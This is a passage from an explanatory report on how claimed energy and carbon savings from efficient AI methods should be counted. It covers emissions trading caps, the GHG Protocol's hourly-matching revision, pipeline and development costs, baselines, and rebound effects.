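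An efficiency method that many companies will use for years is closer to the long-run case, while a paper's single experiment is closer to the short-run one. Authors who convert kilowatt-hours into "carbon saved" rarely say which case they mean.

### When a cap fixes total emissions

All of these calculations assume that a cut in a power station's emissions is not offset by higher emissions elsewhere, which may be untrue under a binding cap on emissions. The European Union's Emissions Trading System limits the combined emissions of power stations, heavy industry, and some aviation and shipping. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can trade allowances or keep them for later years.

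If the laboratory is in the EU and its 360 kWh saving makes a gas plant emit 144 kg less, the plant's owner needs 0.144 fewer allowances. The owner can sell them to a steelworks or buy fewer, which leaves more for others at a slightly lower price. If the number of allowances is fixed and companies eventually use them all, total emissions stay the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface elsewhere. The saved electricity still makes the emissions cap cheaper to meet.

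The same argument applies to extra consumption. Under a fixed cap, a new data centre on a European grid raises the price of allowances but not the total emitted. Anyone who dismisses efficiency savings for this reason should also accept that AI's growth adds nothing to emissions under the cap.

One reply is that the number of allowances is no longer fixed. Since 2019, the EU has run a reserve that withholds allowances from auction when companies hold too many unused ones, and a 2018 reform provided for cancelling part of the reserve from 2023. Perino (2018) pointed out in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* that a saving that leaves allowances unused adds to the surplus, so the reserve takes in more allowances and some of them are cancelled. Part of an early saving therefore lowers total emissions, but this effect ends once the surplus is small enough that the reserve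 stops taking in allowances.

The EU revised the rules again in 2023. Under that version, the amount withheld each year depends on the surplus:

| Unused allowances | Withheld from auction over a year |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | everything above 833 million |
| Below 833 million | none |

The EU cancels whatever the reserve holds above 400 million allowances. If a saving leaves one extra allowance unused and the surplus stays above 1,096 million, the reserve withholds 0.24 of an allowance in the first year, 24% of the remaining 0.76 in the second, and so on. After five years it has withheld about 0.75 of the allowance (1 − 0.76⁵). If the EU cancels all of that, about 107 of the laboratory's 144 kg are a lasting reduction. When the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million, one extra unused allowance makes the reserve withhold one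 more, so the whole saving could last. Below 833 million, the waterbed effect applies in full.

The timing of a saving can reverse this result. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, examined expected future savings. If traders expect lower demand for allowances in ten years, the price drops now, companies emit more, and the surplus shrinks. The reserve then takes in fewer allowances, and the EU cancels fewer. In their analysis, a policy that cuts demand far enough in the future can increase total emissions. A one-off saving this year and a lasting efficiency gain that everyone expects to spread could therefore have opposite effects under the same rules.

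Governments also choose the cap. The EU has tightened it several times, and cheap allowances probably make further tightening easier to agree on. If so, efficiency gains help lower later caps, although nobody can trace a particular tonne saved to a particular training method. The 2023 law also called for another review in 2026, so the cancellation rules may change again.

The EU cap covers only part of these emissions. Much of the world's AI computing takes place outside the EU, including in many American states that don't cap power-station emissions. Methane leaks from gas fields abroad and emissions from chip factories in Asia also fall outside the cap, so cutting them does not free any European allowances.

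### The revision of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

The GHG Protocol is revising its electricity rules, which figures such as Google's 94 grams depend on. The revision began in 2022, and a group of about 45 experts spent two years on proposals. In July 2025, the Protocol's standards board voted ten to one to put the market-based changes to public consultation, according to the minutes (GHG Protocol, 2026).

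The main change would require large organisations to match their certificates to their electricity consumption hour by hour. At present a company needs to match them only "as close as possible" in time, and in practice it can match them over a year. The proposal would also require that the clean electricity could plausibly reach the place where the company uses power. Smaller organisations could continue with annual matching, and a clause could protect existing long-term contracts.

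Suppose a data centre draws one megawatt around the clock, or 24 megawatt-hours a day, and buys certificates for that amount from a solar farm that generates three megawatts for eight hours a day. Annual matching counts all of the data centre's electricity as clean, while hourly matching counts only the eight megawatt-hours it uses while the sun shines. If the other 16 megawatt-hours are counted at an emissions rate of 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, switching from annual to hourly matching raises its reported emissions from zero to eight tonnes a day.

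Hourly matching would also change the carbon saving that can be claimed for an efficient model. Under annual matching, this data centre reports no emissions whether or not it becomes more efficient. Under hourly matching, saving a kilowatt-hour at midnight would cut reported emissions by 500 grams, but saving one at noon would not change them. Google describes round-the-clock carbon-free electricity as an ambition. By that standard, any part of its 251-gram credit that comes from generation at other hours, or on grids that could not deliver the power, would no longer count.

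Supporters argue that the change would make the figures more accurate. The GHG Protocol wants a method that does not systematically overstate or understate emissions from the electricity a company buys and uses. Many also expect the change to increase investment, because a company that has to match its nighttime electricity use with clean power must pay for batteries, geothermal plants or other sources that it has little reason to buy under annual matching.

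Opponents reply that the market-based figure records purchases, so it does not need a physical link between a company's consumption and a power station. They also object to the cost of collecting and auditing hourly data, which many utilities and certificate registries do not yet supply. Companies that find the rules too demanding may stop buying clean electricity, which would leave less money for new plants than the looser rules do.

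Some respondents think hourly matching addresses the wrong problem and would accept only certificates from newer projects. An old dam's certificates can match electricity use at midnight, but buying them adds no clean electricity at any hour.

*System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (Xu, Ricks and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on investment. In its simulations of American grids, annual matching had little effect on long-run emissions because buyers mostly paid for plants that investors would have built anyway. Hourly matching cut emissions but cost buyers considerably more. This supports the case for hourly matching among companies that keep buying, but it does not settle how many would stop, which is the opponents' main concern.

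The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. The GHG Protocol reported that support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Environmental groups and academics were split, while data providers and organisations that run emissions reporting programmes were more favourable. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so overall support mostly reflects the views of those who would have to comply or advise on compliance.

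The proposals for location-based figures would require companies to use the most precise carbon intensity that is free, public and from a credible source. This could mean replacing annual averages with hourly regional figures of the kind OpenAI used. Some respondents welcomed the change because it would give companies credit for running work when electricity is cleaner. Others doubted that such shifts reduce actual emissions much, a doubt that also underlies the distinction between average and marginal intensity.

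In July 2026, the board responded by asking for further work on several market-based methods, each reflecting a different view of how buying electricity affects the climate. The GHG Protocol is now considering whether to let companies report under more than one method. This might satisfy more of the respondents, but it could give a company several official carbon figures for the same electricity, and therefore several different savings from the same efficiency gain.

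The timetable has also slipped. The GHG Protocol originally expected to publish the final electricity standard in 2027, but it is now merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* puts a draft of the combined standard in the second quarter of 2027, and OneStop ESG puts publication in the last quarter of 2028.

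A separate standard may cover consequential claims, including the emissions that a clean electricity project prevents. The Protocol consulted on methods for electricity alongside its other proposals, and Trellis expects a draft in the second quarter of 2027. Companies would report these effects outside their inventories, so an estimate of emissions prevented elsewhere could not reduce their own reported totals.

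Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. The disclosure would not change a company's market-based total, but readers could see how much of the clean electricity counted in that total was generated at different times from the company's consumption.

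## How pre-processing and other pipeline costs offset a saving

All of these accounting rules start from the kilowatt-hours saved, a figure that in the running example comes from comparing two training runs. That comparison leaves out data preparation, failed runs and the model's later use. A method that saves energy in one stage may use more in another, and it usually leaves several stages unchanged.

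Suppose the laboratory's method needs less training because it uses a filtered dataset, and the filtering takes 250 kWh. The training run still uses 840 kWh instead of 1,200, but the net saving falls from 360 kWh to 110, or 9% of the original 1,200. If the filtering takes 400 kWh, the laboratory uses 40 kWh more than it did with the old method. A second run on the same filtered data turns this into a net saving of 320 kWh, because the two runs save 720 kWh and the laboratory filters the data only once.

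### Two formulas

An upfront cost pays for itself after enough uses:

break-even uses = extra upfront energy / energy saved per use

If filtering the data takes 400 kWh and each training run then saves 360 kWh, the laboratory needs two runs to save energy overall, because 400/360 is about 1.1. The same calculation applies when the saving comes from each query the finished model answers. Only extra energy counts against the saving, so filtering that the laboratory would have done anyway, for instance to remove private information, is left out.

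Another formula gives the effect of improving one stage on the total. If a stage accounts for a share p of all the energy and becomes s times as efficient, its share falls from p to p/s, so the total falls by

p(1 − 1/s)

Suppose the laboratory's final training run accounts for 1,200 kWh of a project that uses 6,000 kWh, so the run's share of the energy, p, is 0.2. The new method makes the run 1.43 times as efficient, which cuts the run's energy by 30% and the project's by 6%. Even if the run used no energy, the project would save only 20%. Computer designers use a formula of the same form, Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program becomes when they speed up part of it.

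Pipeline stages that stay the same lower the percentage saved but not the kilowatt-hours. The laboratory's saving of 360 kWh is 30% of a project that uses 1,200 kWh and 6% of one that uses 6,000 kWh. Extra work, such as added pre-processing, lowers both figures, and only extra work can turn a saving into a loss. Critics who say a paper ignored the rest of the pipeline could mean the unchanged stages or the extra work.

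### Selecting the training data

Developers often filter data when they fine-tune a language model, or train an existing model further for a particular task. A data selection method scores every example in a large collection and keeps the most useful ones. Training on fewer examples takes less computation, but scoring also takes computation, including for the examples the method discards.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested whether the saving exceeds the cost. They fine-tuned over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using between 2.5% and 100% of the data, and counted the operations for scoring and training together. The table compares the cost of scoring with one full training pass over the collection of about 100 million tokens:

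| Method | Basis of the score | Operations for scoring | Share of a full pass, 7B model | Share of a full pass, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | words shared with examples of the target task | 10⁸ | almost none | almost none |
| Embed | similarity according to a small model | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.1% |
| PPL | how well a 7B model predicts the text | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 33% | 3% |
| LESS | how training on the example would change a 7B model | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 176% | 16% |

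LESS takes a lot of computation because estimating how an example would change a model requires about as much calculation as training on it. LESS also trains the model briefly before scoring the examples. Choosing 5% of the data with LESS and then training a 7-billion-parameter model on it takes about 1.8 times as many operations as training on all the data. For a 70-billion-parameter model, if the smaller model still does the scoring, selection and training together take only about 21% of the operations needed to train on all the data.

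When Yin and Rush compared methods using equal amounts of training data and ignored the compute needed for scoring, LESS consistently gave the best results. When they included that compute, BM25 and Embed did better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and PPL and LESS became competitive only at 70 billion. Yin and Rush fitted curves to these results and estimate that PPL becomes worthwhile when the model being trained is about five times as large as the scoring model, and LESS when it is about ten times as large.

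Pre-processing can also be worth the compute if its results are reused. LESS can store its calculations for the training examples and use them to select data for other tasks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it matched the best results for a given amount of compute when Yin and Rush divided the compute for those calculations among 10 tasks, and beat them with 20 tasks.

These results count operations, not energy, so the exact break-even points could shift on a real machine, but the difference between 1% and 176% of a full pass is too large for that to matter much. Timing only the step that picks the examples would matter more. In Yin and Rush's breakdown of LESS, that step takes less than a minute, while computing the scores takes 48 hours.

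*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) limits compute by capping the number of examples the model processes in training. Within that cap, its method chooses how many examples to use and which ones. Any calculation of the net saving would also have to include the operations used to compare possible selections.

### Storing and preparing data

Even without a selection step, machines have to store the data, read it and convert it into a form the model can use. *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes this work at Meta, whose recommendation models predict what users will click on. It reports that storage and preparation could draw more power than the graphics processors that trained the models.

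If data storage and preparation take half the power, making the graphics processors 1.43 times as efficient saves 15% of the total instead of 30%. Meta's engineers cut the power needed for storage and preparation by a factor of 2.59, which would save 31% of the total with the same even split.

One of those changes sped up one stage of the pipeline but slowed another. Each record held thousands of features, such as the pages a user had liked, and a training job had to read all of them to get the few it needed. Storing each feature separately doubled the speed at which servers prepared the data. But the disks then had to fetch many small, scattered pieces, and storage throughput fell by 97%, a loss that measurements of the preparation servers alone would not have shown. The engineers recovered the throughput by reading neighbouring pieces together, then raised it further by placing popular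 features side by side and storing the data in larger blocks.

Storage accounts for an unusually large share of the energy used to train recommendation models, because each dataset takes up petabytes and a training job typically reads its data only once. Text for a language model takes up far less space, so storage is probably a much smaller share. Preparing the text can still use a lot of energy if other models filter or write it.

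### Failed runs and development

A published training run usually follows many unpublished ones. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of one of their own projects, a model that analyses the grammar of sentences, and found 4,789 training jobs over about six months. The jobs took 239,942 processor-hours, while training the model once took 120.

In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used to develop and train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Development included failed runs, tests of different settings and small models trained to predict how larger ones would perform. It used 459 MWh and the final training runs used 913 MWh, so development accounted for about a third of the total.

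For the institute's next generation, Olmo 3, development was a far larger share. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, estimate the project's emissions as follows:

| Part of the project | Emissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 tonnes | 15% |
| Development | 2,757 tonnes | 65% |
| Generating synthetic data | 675 tonnes | 16% |
| Manufacturing the hardware | 172 tonnes | 4% |

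Excluding synthetic data, development took 82% of the processor-hours. This is a steep rise from the older models, for which the 2026 paper gives a development share of about 50% of total compute, while the figures in the 2025 paper work out to 41% of processor-hours.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages. After initial training on general text, developers now run several more stages, such as training on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. Each stage has its own settings to test. Development took 68.5% of the processor-hours for initial training and over 91% for each post-training stage. The pattern may hold for larger companies too. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu that final training runs make up only 10% to 23% of research computing costs at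 three AI companies.

The final pretraining run of the largest Olmo 3 model used about 1,423 MWh, or 12% of the project's 12,300 MWh. A method that saved 30% of the energy on that run alone would have cut the project's total by only 3.5%.

But the same figures can also favour an efficient method. The 2025 paper uses a formula from Schwartz and colleagues in which the cost of a result is proportional to

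cost of processing one example × number of examples × number of experiments

A method that cuts the energy needed to process each example by 30% saves energy in the experiments as well as in the final run. If it had applied to all training for Olmo 3, including development, it would have cut the project's operating energy by about 25%, provided that the researchers did not run more experiments because each one used less energy. Counting development can therefore strengthen or weaken a paper's claimed saving, depending on which stages its method applies to.

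A new method may also need more tuning than the old one. Suppose the laboratory needs five extra test runs to find settings, each a quarter as long as a full run. The tests use 1,050 kWh in total, and if each full run saves 360 kWh, it takes three full runs to recover that energy. A paper that reports only the best run leaves out the energy used for tuning. The next user may not have to repeat the tests if the settings work elsewhere.

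The stages within a pipeline can differ just as much in energy use. After the training stages they share, the version of the large Olmo 3 model that writes out long chains of reasoning used 17 times as much energy as the version that answers directly. Generating practice answers for reinforcement learning took 87% of that energy. The processors that updated the model's weights were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for those answers. Halving the energy used to generate answers would have cut the energy for this part of the work by 43.5%, compared with 6.5% for halving the energy of everything else.

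### Distillation, pruning and synthetic data

Some methods use extra energy before a model's release to reduce the energy needed to run it. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model. In pruning, developers remove weights that contribute little and usually train the model again to recover its accuracy. Both methods save energy overall only if the model is used enough for the later savings to exceed the extra energy used before release.

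Suppose distillation takes 50 MWh and the smaller model saves 0.5 watt-hours per query. The saving offsets this energy after 100 million queries. A popular service might handle that many in a day, but a university project might never reach that number. If the developer also used 1,000 MWh to train the teacher solely for this purpose, the break-even point rises to 2.1 billion queries. If the teacher already existed as a separate product, most of its training energy would have been used anyway.

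Longer training can also reduce the emissions from using a model, because a small model that learns from much more text can sometimes replace a larger one. Training Meta's Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens emitted 31 tonnes, while training Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion emitted 420, according to figures that Morrison and colleagues collected in 2025. If the longer training let users replace a model that emitted 0.01 grams more per answer, it would take about 39 billion answers to offset the extra 389 tonnes.

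Synthetic data, which other models write or rewrite, can raise the quality of a model without making it larger. Generating this data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million processor-hours on Frontier, an American supercomputer, and produced an estimated 675 tonnes of emissions, slightly more than all the final training runs. The estimate is rough, since it matches what the carbon intensity and overheads of the project's data centre in Texas would give, although Frontier is in Tennessee. Even so, a claim that synthetic data saves energy in training should include the energy used to produce the data.

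### The dispute over architecture search

The best-known argument about upfront energy use concerns neural architecture search, in which a program tries many model designs and keeps the best. Mehlin and colleagues call it a controversial energy-saving technique because the search itself needs so much computing, but they include it in their survey because the resulting models can save energy later.

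Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions of the search that produced the Evolved Transformer design. The researchers who ran the search had reported that it took 979 million training steps, but not how much energy it used. Strubell's team assumed that each step took as long as a step in training the full Transformer (Big) on eight P100 graphics processors. On that assumption, they estimated that the search took 274,120 hours, used 656,347 kWh and produced 626,155 pounds (284,019 kg) of emissions.

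Google ran the search, and its researchers later used internal records to put the emissions at 3,223 kg, 88 times less than the 2019 estimate (Patterson, 2022, *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*). Most of the gap comes from the amount of computation. The search tested designs on a small substitute task and enlarged only the best ones, but the 2019 estimate assumed full-sized training throughout, which overstated the computation by a factor of 18.7. The remaining factor of about 5 comes from Google's more efficient chips and data centre.

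*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* also lists carbon intensity among the causes of the gap between the two estimates. Judging by the published numbers, it made almost no difference. The search used 7.5 MWh, and both estimates work out to about 430 grams per kilowatt-hour, so energy alone accounts for the gap.

Google's researchers had an interest in a low figure, but they also had records that outsiders could not see. They called the earlier estimate understandable, given outsiders' lack of access and the original paper's subtle description of the substitute task.

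Other writers then made a larger mistake by treating the emissions from the search as the emissions from training the model it found. They reported that training Evolved Transformer emitted as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. The layout of the 2019 paper made this mistake easy. Its summary table lists the 626,155 pounds under the heading "Training one model", just below the 192 pounds for Transformer (Big), and only the words "w/ neural architecture search" mark the difference. Training the model that the search found took 120 chip-hours on Google's TPUs and, according to Patterson, emitted 2.4 kg.

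By these figures, the search emitted about 1,300 times as much as the training, but that ratio partly reflects a difference in carbon intensity. Patterson and colleagues give 30 kWh for the training run, which makes its intensity 80 grams per kilowatt-hour, after crediting clean electricity that Google had bought in Iowa. The search used 250 times as much energy as the training, so confusing the search with the training is a serious error in either energy or emissions.

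Whether the search saved energy overall depends on the size of the models that people later trained with the design. For models of the original size, training on Google's chips took 30 kWh with the new design and 40 kWh with the old one, so recovering 7,500 kWh would take about 750 training runs. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* calls such a search a net gain if people train the resulting model "more than a few times", which is far too optimistic for models of this size.

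For a large model, a single training run can save more energy than the search used. Google used the new design for Meena, a chatbot whose training took 232 MWh and emitted 96 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the old design would have emitted 48 tonnes more, 15 times the emissions of the search. This implies a saving of a third. If the saving were only 16%, as in their comparison of the two translation models on P100 processors, the new design would still have saved about six times the energy of the search.

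Searches that find nothing useful also use energy. If only one search in five produced a design that people adopted, that design would have to save as much energy as all five searches used just to break even. Papers about successful searches do not report how many others failed, so they may overstate the technique's benefit. But an openly published design can also save energy for people who had no part in the search, and its inventors may never learn how often others use it.

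### Cost per use over a model's life

Life cycle assessment counts upfront and recurring environmental impacts together. In the standard four-stage method, the analyst defines the functional unit and system boundary, lists the resources used and the pollution released, converts these into effects such as global warming, and checks which parts of the process matter most and how reliable the data are.

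Written as a formula, the cost that Fernandez and colleagues assign to each request is

cost per use = cost of running the model + share of hardware manufacture + (experiments + training) / lifetime uses

Their example is OLMo 2 7B, for which Morrison and colleagues had measured both training and use in 2025. Training emitted 52 tonnes. In a test with 2,400 prompts, the model emitted about 0.050 grams per request when requests arrived at an average of one per second, and 0.0025 grams when they all arrived at once and the processor could work on large batches. Leaving out experiments and hardware, the formula gives:

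| Lifetime requests | Training emissions per request | Total, one request per second | Total, large batches | Saving from large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.052 g | 0.102 g | 0.055 g | 46% |
| 10 billion | 0.0052 g | 0.055 g | 0.0077 g | 86% |
| 100 billion | 0.0005 g | 0.050 g | 0.0030 g | 94% |

Large batches cut the emissions from running the model by 95% in every row. Total emissions fall by nearly as much for a heavily used model, but by less than half for one that answers only a billion requests. Including the 65 tonnes emitted in developing the 7-billion-parameter models would lower the percentage savings further, although several models share those emissions.

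Fernandez and colleagues conclude that upfront energy use matters until a model has served billions of requests, and that the energy per request remains very sensitive to lifetime use until the model has served at least tens of billions. Efficient serving increases the number of requests a model can handle before running it has used more energy than training it. For OLMo 2 7B, Morrison and colleagues put that number at 1.05 billion if requests arrive one per second and 20.9 billion if they are processed in large batches. Their measurements of serving energy leave out some server overhead, such as keeping the model in memory, so a real service would probably reach that point after fewer requests.

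The weak part of the formula is the number of lifetime uses, which a developer has to guess when releasing a model. A high guess makes the upfront energy look negligible. The developers of an open model may never find out the true number, because other people download the model and run it on their own machines. If developers published the upfront energy and the energy per use separately, readers could apply their own estimate of lifetime uses.

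### When serving users dominates

Companies with very popular models can reply that training and development hardly affect their total energy use. Fernandez and colleagues cite reports that running models for users takes 70% of Meta's AI power and 60% of Google's. Patterson and colleagues quote higher estimates, 80% to 90% of machine-learning work according to Nvidia and 90% according to Amazon. If serving users takes 90% of a model's energy, a design that doubles training energy but cuts serving energy by 20% lowers the total by 8%, because training rises from 10 to 20 units and serving falls from 90 to 72.

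The reply is right about such models, and it is a good reason to accept training that uses more energy if the model then uses less to run. The reply does not apply to the many models that few people use, or to those trained only as experiments. A 60% share also leaves a large remainder. Google's figure comes from one week in April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, before chatbots became popular and development pipelines grew to their current length, so the split may have changed in either direction.

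The share formula also applies to the pipeline that serves users. Elsworth and colleagues split the 0.24 watt-hours for Google's median Gemini prompt into 0.14 for the chips that run the model, 0.06 for the host computer's processor and memory, 0.02 for idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and 0.02 for cooling and other overhead. They measured the power of whole machines, including those running smaller models that route and rank prompts, and divided the energy by the number of prompts.

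If the model's chips used half as much energy and nothing else changed, the prompt would need 0.17 watt-hours, a saving of 29%. A benchmark that metered only those chips would show 50%. In practice, the other parts would change too, depending on how the saving came about:

| Energy per prompt (Wh) | May 2025 | Chips draw half the power | Chips and host work half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that run the model | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
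| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Saving | | 32% | 45% |

The calculation assumes that overhead stays proportional to the machines' energy use and that the idle reserve does not shrink. A faster model saves more than one that only draws less power, because it also frees the host computer sooner. If Google then kept fewer machines in reserve, the saving would be closer to 50%.

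Elsworth and colleagues attribute part of their 33-fold reduction in energy per prompt to distillation from larger models, but they leave out training and data storage, so their comparison omits the energy used to train the larger models and distill the smaller ones. Including it probably would not change the conclusion at Gemini's scale. The reported saving is about 7.7 watt-hours per prompt, so 6.5 billion prompts would offset even an extra 50 GWh, four times what the whole Olmo 3 project used.

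## Whether less energy per task means less energy in total

A break-even count such as Gemini's 6.5 billion prompts assumes that every prompt would otherwise have gone to the older, less efficient model, but people might never have sent some of them. No one can measure how much energy would have been used without the newer model, so the estimated saving depends on an assumption about it. A different assumption can shrink the saving or turn it into an increase.

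### The choice of baseline

Suppose that another group has already published a method that reaches the laboratory's target accuracy with 900 kWh per run. The laboratory's new method, at 840 kWh, then has three possible baselines:

| What the laboratory would otherwise have done | Energy without the new method | Effect of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Used its old method | 1,200 kWh | −360 kWh (−30%) |
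| Used the best published alternative | 900 kWh | −60 kWh (−7%) |
| Trained no model | 0 kWh | +840 kWh |

The 30% saving is correct for a laboratory that would otherwise have kept its old method. A laboratory choosing among current methods would save only 7%, and for anyone deciding whether to train a model at all, training would add the full 840 kWh to their energy use.

An outdated baseline can greatly inflate a claimed saving. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* reports that matching the quality of the original Transformer took 83 times less energy in 2021 than in 2017 and emitted 747 times less carbon. The baseline is the 2017 model trained on a P100 graphics processor in an average data centre. The 2021 figures are for Primer, a newer design that is 4.2 times as fast, trained on Google's own chips in a Google data centre with much cleaner electricity.

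By 2021, Google could already use Evolved Transformer, which was 1.3 times as fast as the original Transformer. Primer was therefore about 3.2 times as fast as the best earlier design. If energy use is proportional to running time on the same chips, then for every 100 kWh used in the 2017 baseline, Evolved Transformer would have used about 3.9 kWh on the 2021 hardware and Primer about 1.2 kWh. Primer's saving is 98.8 kWh compared with the 2017 baseline but only 2.7 kWh compared with Evolved Transformer, about one thirty-seventh as much.

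The paper states its baseline, but later accounts can leave out such details. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), citing a Google environmental report, credits "model optimization" with cutting training energy by up to 100 times and emissions by up to 1,000 times. Google's researchers gave the same figures in 2022, but for better models, chips, data centres and locations combined. They estimated that better models alone cut computation by a factor of about 5 to 10.

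Comparing a model with no model at all matters most when a company adds AI to a product that already worked without it. Gujral and colleagues give the example of a search engine that makes AI search the default. Suppose an ordinary search uses 0.05 watt-hours, the first version of the AI answer adds 1 watt-hour, and an improved version adds 0.2. The company can report an 80% saving per answer, although each search now uses five times as much energy as it did without AI. The total may still be modest. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that replacing all conventional searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 terawatt-hours (4 billion kilowatt-hours) a year, under 1% of what data centres use.

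Using a model can also save energy compared with not using one. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites a study of Google Maps users in which AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%.

### Rebound and Jevons' paradox

Even when the saving per task is measured against the right baseline, total energy use also depends on the number of tasks, which may change. Rebound is extra use, caused by lower cost, that cancels part or all of an efficiency gain. It is direct when people use more of the service that became cheaper.

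If the laboratory did ten runs a year with its old method, using 12,000 kWh, it would expect the new method to save 3,600 kWh. If it then does more runs only because each one is cheaper, the results are:

| Runs per year | Energy | Remaining saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,400 kWh | 3,600 kWh | 0% |
| 12 | 10,080 kWh | 1,920 kWh | 47% |
| 15 | 12,600 kWh | none (600 kWh more than before) | 117% |

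With twelve runs, the laboratory still saves energy, but only about half as much as it expected. With fifteen, it uses more than before. A rebound above 100% like this is called Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about coal in 1865. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his view that it is "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

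*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) gives the growth in use that cancels a saving exactly. If each task takes a fraction η less energy, total energy is unchanged when use grows by

η / (1 − η)

For the laboratory, energy per task falls by 30% (η = 0.3), so the total saving disappears when use grows by 43%. Google cut the energy per median prompt 33-fold, so its total saving would disappear only if people sent 33 times as many prompts, assuming that the average prompt improved as much as the median.

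*Efficiency Is Not Enough* describes how rebound could arise in research. A researcher makes a model faster to train on a single graphics processor, then uses the time saved to train for longer, add data and try more settings. This can use more energy than a limited search with the slower model. For example, suppose the researcher used to try 10 settings for 10 hours each at 0.3 kW, which takes 30 kWh. Doubling the speed would cut this to 15 kWh, but if the researcher then tries 20 settings for 10 hours each, the project takes 60 kWh.

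The paper gives this as an illustration and does not measure how often it happens. The researcher also gets something from the extra 45 kWh, probably a better model, so the two projects do not produce the same result. If the researcher had needed the wider search anyway, the slower model would have used 120 kWh, and the faster one saved half of that.

Luccioni and colleagues call a rebound effect indirect when savings on one product lead to more consumption of another, and economy-wide when an innovation changes production across many industries. These effects are much harder to attribute to a particular efficient model.

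The way a method saves energy affects how much rebound to expect. A method that needs 30% fewer operations typically frees the machines sooner, so it lowers the hardware cost of a run as well as the electricity bill. A power limit on the chips can save a similar share of their energy but slow the run. If the hardware costs more than the electricity, the slower run may be no cheaper, and a laboratory would have little reason to do more runs.

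### The plateau prediction

In 2022, Google researchers predicted that total carbon emissions from training would level off and then shrink within the decade if "all ML communities embrace these best practices". The practices are using efficient models, specialised chips, efficient cloud data centres and locations with clean electricity. The prediction does not cover emissions from using models or making hardware.

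*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* supports its prediction with two trends. Machine learning's share of Google's energy use stayed between 10% and 15% from 2019 to 2021, even though the use of machine learning grew. Worldwide, data centres' electricity use rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018 while their computing capacity rose by 550%, so energy per unit of capacity fell by about 84%. A 2010 forecast had put the rise in electricity use at 70%.

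The history is good evidence that efficiency can keep pace with demand for years. The Google figures are weaker evidence, because machine learning's share of energy use stayed stable while the total grew, so its own use grew too. The researchers write that it grew at a rate comparable with Google's overall use, and that budget limits may partly explain why its share stayed stable.

Luccioni and colleagues reply that total energy consumption does not necessarily fall when a model becomes more efficient, and that a rise is highly plausible. They point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient. They concede that similar warnings during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because the forecasters had poor data and underestimated efficiency gains. But they see no guarantee that warnings about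 AI will also prove wrong.

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that using less energy per task may not reduce the total. Demand for earlier services eventually levelled off, since people can watch only so much video. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps, can keep improving their answers with more computation, so developers can put any efficiency gain into longer reasoning. They conclude that demand has no natural saturation point. That may be true of how much computation the models can use, but price also limits demand, since many customers will not pay ten times as much for a slightly better answer.

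### Five tests for a claim about totals

Gujral and colleagues propose five tests for deciding when an efficiency gain supports a claim that a whole system is becoming sustainable. The table applies them to the plateau prediction:

| Test | Question | The plateau prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Does the claim concern totals or only energy or emissions per task? | It concerns total training emissions, though much of the evidence is about single training runs. |
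| Boundary | Which activities and impacts does it count? | It counts the electricity for training but not hardware manufacture or the use of finished models. |
| Reinvestment | What happens to the savings? | Cheaper training could pay for larger models and more runs. |
| Burden shifting | Have the impacts fallen or moved elsewhere? | Work can move from training to synthetic data, fine-tuning or serving users. |
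| Governance | What ensures that efficiency lowers the total? | Developers adopt the practices voluntarily, and nothing limits the number of runs. |

Gujral and colleagues find that the prediction fails on reinvestment, burden shifting and governance. The reinvestment objection is strong because the number of runs can't be inferred from the percentage saved on one run. The Google figures partly address the objection about burden shifting because they cover research, development and production together, but they end before the generative AI boom. Final training runs can account for a small share of a project's emissions, as in Olmo 3, where they caused only 15%.

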